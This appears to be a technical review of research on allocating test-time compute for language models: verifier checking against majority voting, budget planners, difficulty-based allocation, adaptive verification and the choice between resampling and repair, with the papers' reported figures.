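For a Llama-3.1-8B model fine-tuned for verification, λ was 2. Generating one solution and checking it with 32 verdicts therefore takes 1 + 2 × 32 = 65 units of compute, as much as generating 65 solutions without checking them.

On 128 MATH problems, checking solutions and choosing the one with the best average verdict took a quarter as many solutions to match majority voting. But at low compute budgets, voting scored higher for the same compute, and checking needed 8 times as much to match it. Voting stopped improving at about 128 solutions. Checking eventually scored 3.8 points higher, or about five more problems out of 128, but it used 128 times the compute, roughly enough for 256 solutions with 32 verdicts each.

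Other models and tests gave the same pattern with different multiples:

| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Compute for the later gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8 points |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | score nearly doubled |

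Once a budget is large enough for checking to be worthwhile, it still has to be split between solutions and verdicts. Singhi and colleagues found that the best number of solutions grew as C^0.57 and the best number of verdicts per solution as C^0.39. With ten times the compute, that means about 3.7 times as many solutions and 2.5 times as many verdicts on each. (The exponents should add up to nearly 1, because the cost is close to λSV when V is large.)

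These results are less relevant for tasks where voting doesn't work, such as writing programs and proofs. They also depend on the quality of each verdict and how much compute it takes. A reward model that gives a score without writing reasoning can use far less compute. The fine-tuned verifier needed up to 16 times less compute to reach the same accuracy as the same model with only a prompt. Checking helped most on the hardest MATH problems, with a relative gain of up to 30%.

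### Planning from a small pilot

Iyengar calculates the division for each task instead of using a fixed rule. The planner, SPLIT, starts with a pilot set of problems with known answers, typically with 8 to 64 samples per problem. From the pilot it estimates how much difficulty varies, how often different models fail on the same problems, and how often the verifier errs. It then uses these estimates in the formula for verified success to compare every option on a list. Each option specifies which one or two models to sample, in what proportions, how many verdicts to collect per answer, and how strict the acceptance threshold should be.

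Iyengar calibrated the planner on half the tasks in each dataset and tested its choices on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each rule lost compared with the best option in hindsight, averaged over budgets:

| Rule | Smallest loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.02 (GPQA) | 0.8 (CodeContests) |
| Exponents from Singhi and colleagues | 0.05 (MATH-500) | 12.0 (MATH) |
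| Always the strongest model | 0.9 (CodeContests) | 12.7 (MATH) |
| Equal shares for all models | 2.3 (CodeContests) | 16.7 (MATH) |
| One verdict per answer | 0.1 (MATH-500) | 2.6 (GPQA) |
| Nine verdicts per answer | 1.7 (MATH-500) | 3.8 (GPQA) |

Every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points somewhere, but the largest losses on MATH are a little unfair. A sample from the 70-billion-parameter Llama model used about eight times as much compute as one from the 8-billion model. With a budget of 4 units, the strongest-model rule produced no answers, though anyone applying it by hand would have switched to the smaller model. The planner did switch, drawing three answers from the smaller model and solving 36% of the problems.

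Extra verdicts helped on GPQA but not on MATH-500, so no fixed number suits both. The best filter threshold also changed with the budget. For software agents on SWE-bench Verified, the planner used no filter with one attempt, a lenient one with two and a stricter one with four or more. A fixed threshold scored 2.6 points lower.

The planner can choose well even when its forecasts are poor. On MATH, its largest forecasting error across the options averaged 11.1 points, but its choices lost only 0.54 points. Most of the error was common to all the options and didn't change their order.

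The 0.8-point figure comes from using the best version of the planner for each dataset. A version that assumed the same verifier error rates for every task lost 2.4 points on SWE-bench Verified, although automatically choosing between two versions lost only 0.6. The pilot must also resemble the later work. When Iyengar used only the oldest of 175 software agents as a small pilot, the forecasts for the newer ones were far too low. All the tests replay stored samples, and some simulate the verifier.

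The budgets also exclude the pilot. On MATH, the pilot takes 32 samples for each of 64 problems, or 2,048 samples per model, all of which must be labelled. This is worthwhile for a long-running service or a large batch of problems, but not for a few dozen questions. The planner does not cover revision, because its formula requires independent attempts.

A simpler improvement is to stop working on a problem once the verifier accepts an answer and use the remaining compute on unsolved problems. On CodeContests, combining this with continual re-planning raised success by 0.56 points over the planner's fixed plan, enough to match the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight. Most of the gain came from stopping early.

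### Reading a budget off a curve

Without a planner, the obvious way to choose the number of samples is to plot accuracy against it and see where the curve flattens. But if the curve is noisy, the point that looks best may do so only by chance. *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026) calculates how much data it takes to rule this out, which requires an error band that covers every point on the curve at once.

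For 100 questions and budgets of up to 64 answers per question, 6,400 answers are enough for an unbiased curve. A standard design needs 192,000 answers to guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the whole curve is within about 3 points of the truth. Sarkar and Baichoo's method used 79,133. It needs fewer because it returns to every question in each round. About three quarters of the variance at 64 answers comes from differences between questions, which don't matter when the list of questions is fixed. The guarantee covers only those 100 questions, and a guarantee for new questions of the same kind takes many more answers.

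Few users will pay to sample dozens of answers, and many may not need to. Across 185 sets of scored answers, the median curve was within about 3 points of its best value by the tenth answer. With scorers like these, the difference between sampling 10 answers and 64 is often smaller than the measurement error.

### Should harder problems get more?

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, established the idea of matching the method to the problem's difficulty. They sorted 500 MATH problems into five groups by how often PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, solved them. For each group, they picked the best method using half of the problems and measured its performance on the other half.

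Snell and colleagues first compared independent answers with revisions by a model trained to correct itself. Spending the whole budget on revision worked best for easy problems, while harder ones often did best with a mixture of independent answers and revisions. This fits the idea that revision helps when the first answer is nearly right. The trained model also turned about 38% of its right answers back into wrong ones, so they used a verifier or a vote to choose an answer from the whole chain of revisions.

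Choosing the mixture by problem difficulty matched or beat best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute, for example 64 samples instead of 256. Choosing between search methods guided by a step-by-step reward model in the same way saved a similar amount. No search method made much progress on the hardest group of problems.

The saving doesn't count the compute needed to estimate how difficult each problem is. Snell and colleagues estimated difficulty from 2,048 samples per problem, 32 times the budget of 64 that the method then used. They also tried using a verifier's scores, which removes the need for an answer key, but this took the same 2,048 samples.

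Later methods often gave harder problems more attempts. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) shows why this can waste most of the budget. By the coverage formula, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the next attempt after k attempts adds p(1 − p)^k to the chance of solving the problem. After ten attempts each, the eleventh adds 0.05 percentage points on a problem with a 50% success rate, 3.5 points at 10%, and 0.5 points at 0.5%, so it should go to the 10% problem. If attempts must be assigned in advance, the best allocation gives few to problems that are nearly certain to be solved and few or none to those with almost no chance of being solved at that budget.

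Bae tested published rules on stored samples with an average of 16 attempts per problem. The best rule gives each problem enough attempts to reach a 95% chance of success, up to a cap. On sets that the model mostly solved, it achieved at least half of the possible gain over dividing attempts equally. On hard sets it achieved at most 13%, even when given every problem's true success rate. Multiplying the average number of attempts by the average success rate gives a rough test of whether the rule will help. The rule worked when the product was 4 or more and failed when it was 1.5 or less, and Bae had no data in between.

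When a checker can stop each problem at its first success, the default is to cycle through the unsolved problems. This is also the best policy if nothing distinguishes the problems beforehand. Allocating compute based on records of a related model's attempts at the same problems can do better, and raised the share that a small Pythia model solved from 14% to about 27%. Asking strong language models to judge difficulty from the problem text added at most 1.7 points on the Pythia models, because a strong model's judgments of difficulty are poor predictors of which problems a weak model fails.

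Past records are common in training and repeated benchmarking but not for new user questions. They can also be misleading. On an easier set with a newer Qwen model, relying on them fully lowered the score by up to 4.2 points under Bae's recommended policy. Mixing them with a neutral estimate removed most or all of the loss.

### Which answers deserve an expensive check?

Some checks cost much more than an answer, such as a long test run or an expert's time. A cheap score can then decide which answers to check. Dughmi, Haghifam and Kalayci (2026), in *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify*, derive the best rule for a sound verifier. Let g be the cost of generating and scoring an answer, v the cost of a check, and h the chance that an answer with a given score will pass. The rule is to check an answer only if h is above a threshold τ that solves

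v × E[max(h − τ, 0)] = τ × g

where E is the average over the generator's answers. The expected cost of finding a right answer is then v/τ.

Suppose generating an answer takes 1 unit of compute and checking it takes 10. One answer in ten gets a high score and has a 50% chance of passing, and the rest have a 1% chance. An answer is worth checking only if its chance of passing is above a threshold, here 25%, so only high-scoring answers should be checked. Finding a right answer this way takes 40 units on average, compared with 186 if every answer is checked. If a check took only 0.1 units, the threshold would fall to about 0.5% and every answer would be worth checking.

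In practice nobody knows h. Dughmi and colleagues' method, ADAP, works in rounds with growing budgets, drawing more answers each time and checking those with the highest scores. It assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of passing. The proof guarantees only that ADAP's expected compute is within 154 times the optimum, but ADAP did much better in experiments. It used 2.9 times less compute on competition mathematics and 5.5 times less on LiveCodeBench than the most efficient fixed policy that solved every problem. Those tests included only problems with at least one right answer among the stored samples. ADAP would never stop on a problem that the model can't solve, so a real system also needs a limit.

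The same approach can apply to single steps of a solution. In *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation via Learned Heuristics over Categorical Structure*, Qu (2026) filters out malformed steps with rules that need no verifier calls, ranks the rest, and varies how many to check at each point. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on MATH, this method reached 55.2% accuracy with an average of 44.8 verifier calls, while beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once, reached 51.8% with 64. That is 30% fewer calls, although the abstract gives 44%. The rule-based filter alone cut the calls from 64 to 58 and raised accuracy from 45.0% to 47.6%.

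*What If We Allocate Test-Time Compute Adaptively?* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) lets the model choose its own tools and search method in each of ten rounds, with a reward model scoring the steps. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 43.8% with a single answer to 65.4% with this method, but the gain includes the effect of much more compute. The method was weaker on the hardest problems, where the reward model was less reliable.

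### When to switch from sampling to repair

Every failed sample is evidence that a problem is hard, which lowers the value of drawing another. Suppose success rates vary across problems according to a beta distribution with parameters α and β. After n failures with a sound verifier, the distribution for that problem becomes Beta(α, β + n), and the chance that the next fresh sample succeeds is

α / (α + β + n)

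With α = 0.5 and β = 1.5, as in the earlier example, a fresh sample's chance of success falls from 25% at the start to 0.5/12, or about 4%, after ten failures. Suppose a repair has a 10% chance of success but uses twice as much compute as a fresh sample because of the extra text. Its chance of success is then 5% for each fresh sample's worth of compute, so after ten failures a repair is the better use of compute.

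In general, if a repair succeeds with probability q and costs c times as much as a fresh sample, it is better once

n > αc/q − α − β

In the example the right-hand side is 8. The two options are equal after eight failures, and repair is ahead from the ninth.

Each failed repair also makes the next one less likely to succeed. If the success rate of repairs varies across problems as Beta(1, 9), its mean is 10% at first and 1/12 after two failed repairs. That is about 4.2% per unit of compute, the same as for a fresh sample after ten failures, so a third failed repair would make it better to return to sampling. This calculation treats failed repairs as evidence only about repair, but they also suggest that the problem is hard, which makes fresh samples less promising too. *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents* (2026) uses a related rule for agents that explore many versions of a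 program. Each version has its own beta distribution, and when the same error keeps recurring, the agent goes back to where the error first appeared and tries another branch.

The repair rate, q, matters most, and it must be measured on problems that several samples have already failed to solve. A rate measured on all failures will be too high, because it includes easy problems that failed once by bad luck. In İşcan's experiment, where eight samples had already failed, fresh attempts and repairs with test results each succeeded a little over 2% of the time. The repair prompts were longer, so continued sampling would have been a better use of compute. GPT-4's Blocksworld results favor repair. After 15 failed samples, each further sample succeeded only a little over 1% of the time, while the loop with error messages probably solved more than half of those problems.

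A repair loop also needs a stopping rule. In a stress test in *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), the share of valid answers rose from 45% to 87% after two repairs, then fell to 12% by the sixth round. With independent resampling, the share stayed between 47% and 85%. The researchers caused the collapse by giving the model a mismatched prompt from the third round on, so the result doesn't predict what happens in ordinary use. But in another test, five compulsory rounds of repair cut accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 10%, even with a fairly good verifier. A system should stop once an answer passes and keep that answer, because even a good verifier can't prevent damage if the loop ignores its verdicts.

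### What to measure first

The most useful pilot uses problems like those the system will later be given, and measures how much success rates vary between problems, how often the verifier misjudges the current generator's answers, and how often a repair works after several fresh samples have failed. It should also record how many tokens each step uses.

The false positive rate takes the most data to estimate. If a verifier rejects all 300 wrong answers in a test, we can be 95% confident that its false positive rate is below 1%. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 wrong answers, all rejected. The answers should come from hard problems, where most of a large budget will go.

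When the checker is sound and takes negligible compute, as Lean does on short proofs, verifier errors don't limit the result. It makes sense to start by taking each problem in turn and sampling solutions until one passes. Comparing the success rate per unit of compute can then guide when to switch to repair or to a stronger model.

When a test suite is imperfect, improving it should usually come before making more attempts. If the tests accept 5% of wrong programs, 16 attempts at a problem the model cannot solve have a 56% chance of producing at least one wrong program that passes. In Bae's simulations on hard problems, a 5% false positive rate removed nearly all the benefit of clever allocation. Repair can't correct wrong programs that pass, because it begins only when a test fails. In one experiment in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026), a Qwen model's first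 programs passed the visible test on all 15 tasks, so repair never began under any form of feedback, though the programs may still have had hidden errors.

**With a fallible judge**, majority voting is the first thing to try if answers are short enough to compare. Extra verdicts are worth the compute only if the pilot shows that they separate right answers from wrong ones on hard problems, and they may not. On GPQA questions that a small Llama model rarely solved, all nine reward models that Bae examined ranked right answers against wrong ones about as well as chance. A stricter threshold doesn't fix this. On the hard problems in Bae's tests, thresholds that accepted 1% of wrong answers accepted only 2 to 15% of right ones.

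A critique from a critic with private information can be worth many samples. If a fresh answer meets a hidden requirement 2% of the time and a critique raises that to 50%, the critique and retry together can use up to 25 times the compute of a fresh sample before resampling becomes the better choice. But Aphale and Singh's robot experiments suggest trying general instructions in the original prompt first. At equal token budgets, retries with short instructions beat blind resampling by 15.9 points at 2,000 tokens and 14.7 points at 5,000. The critic is then needed only for requirements that nobody thought to state.
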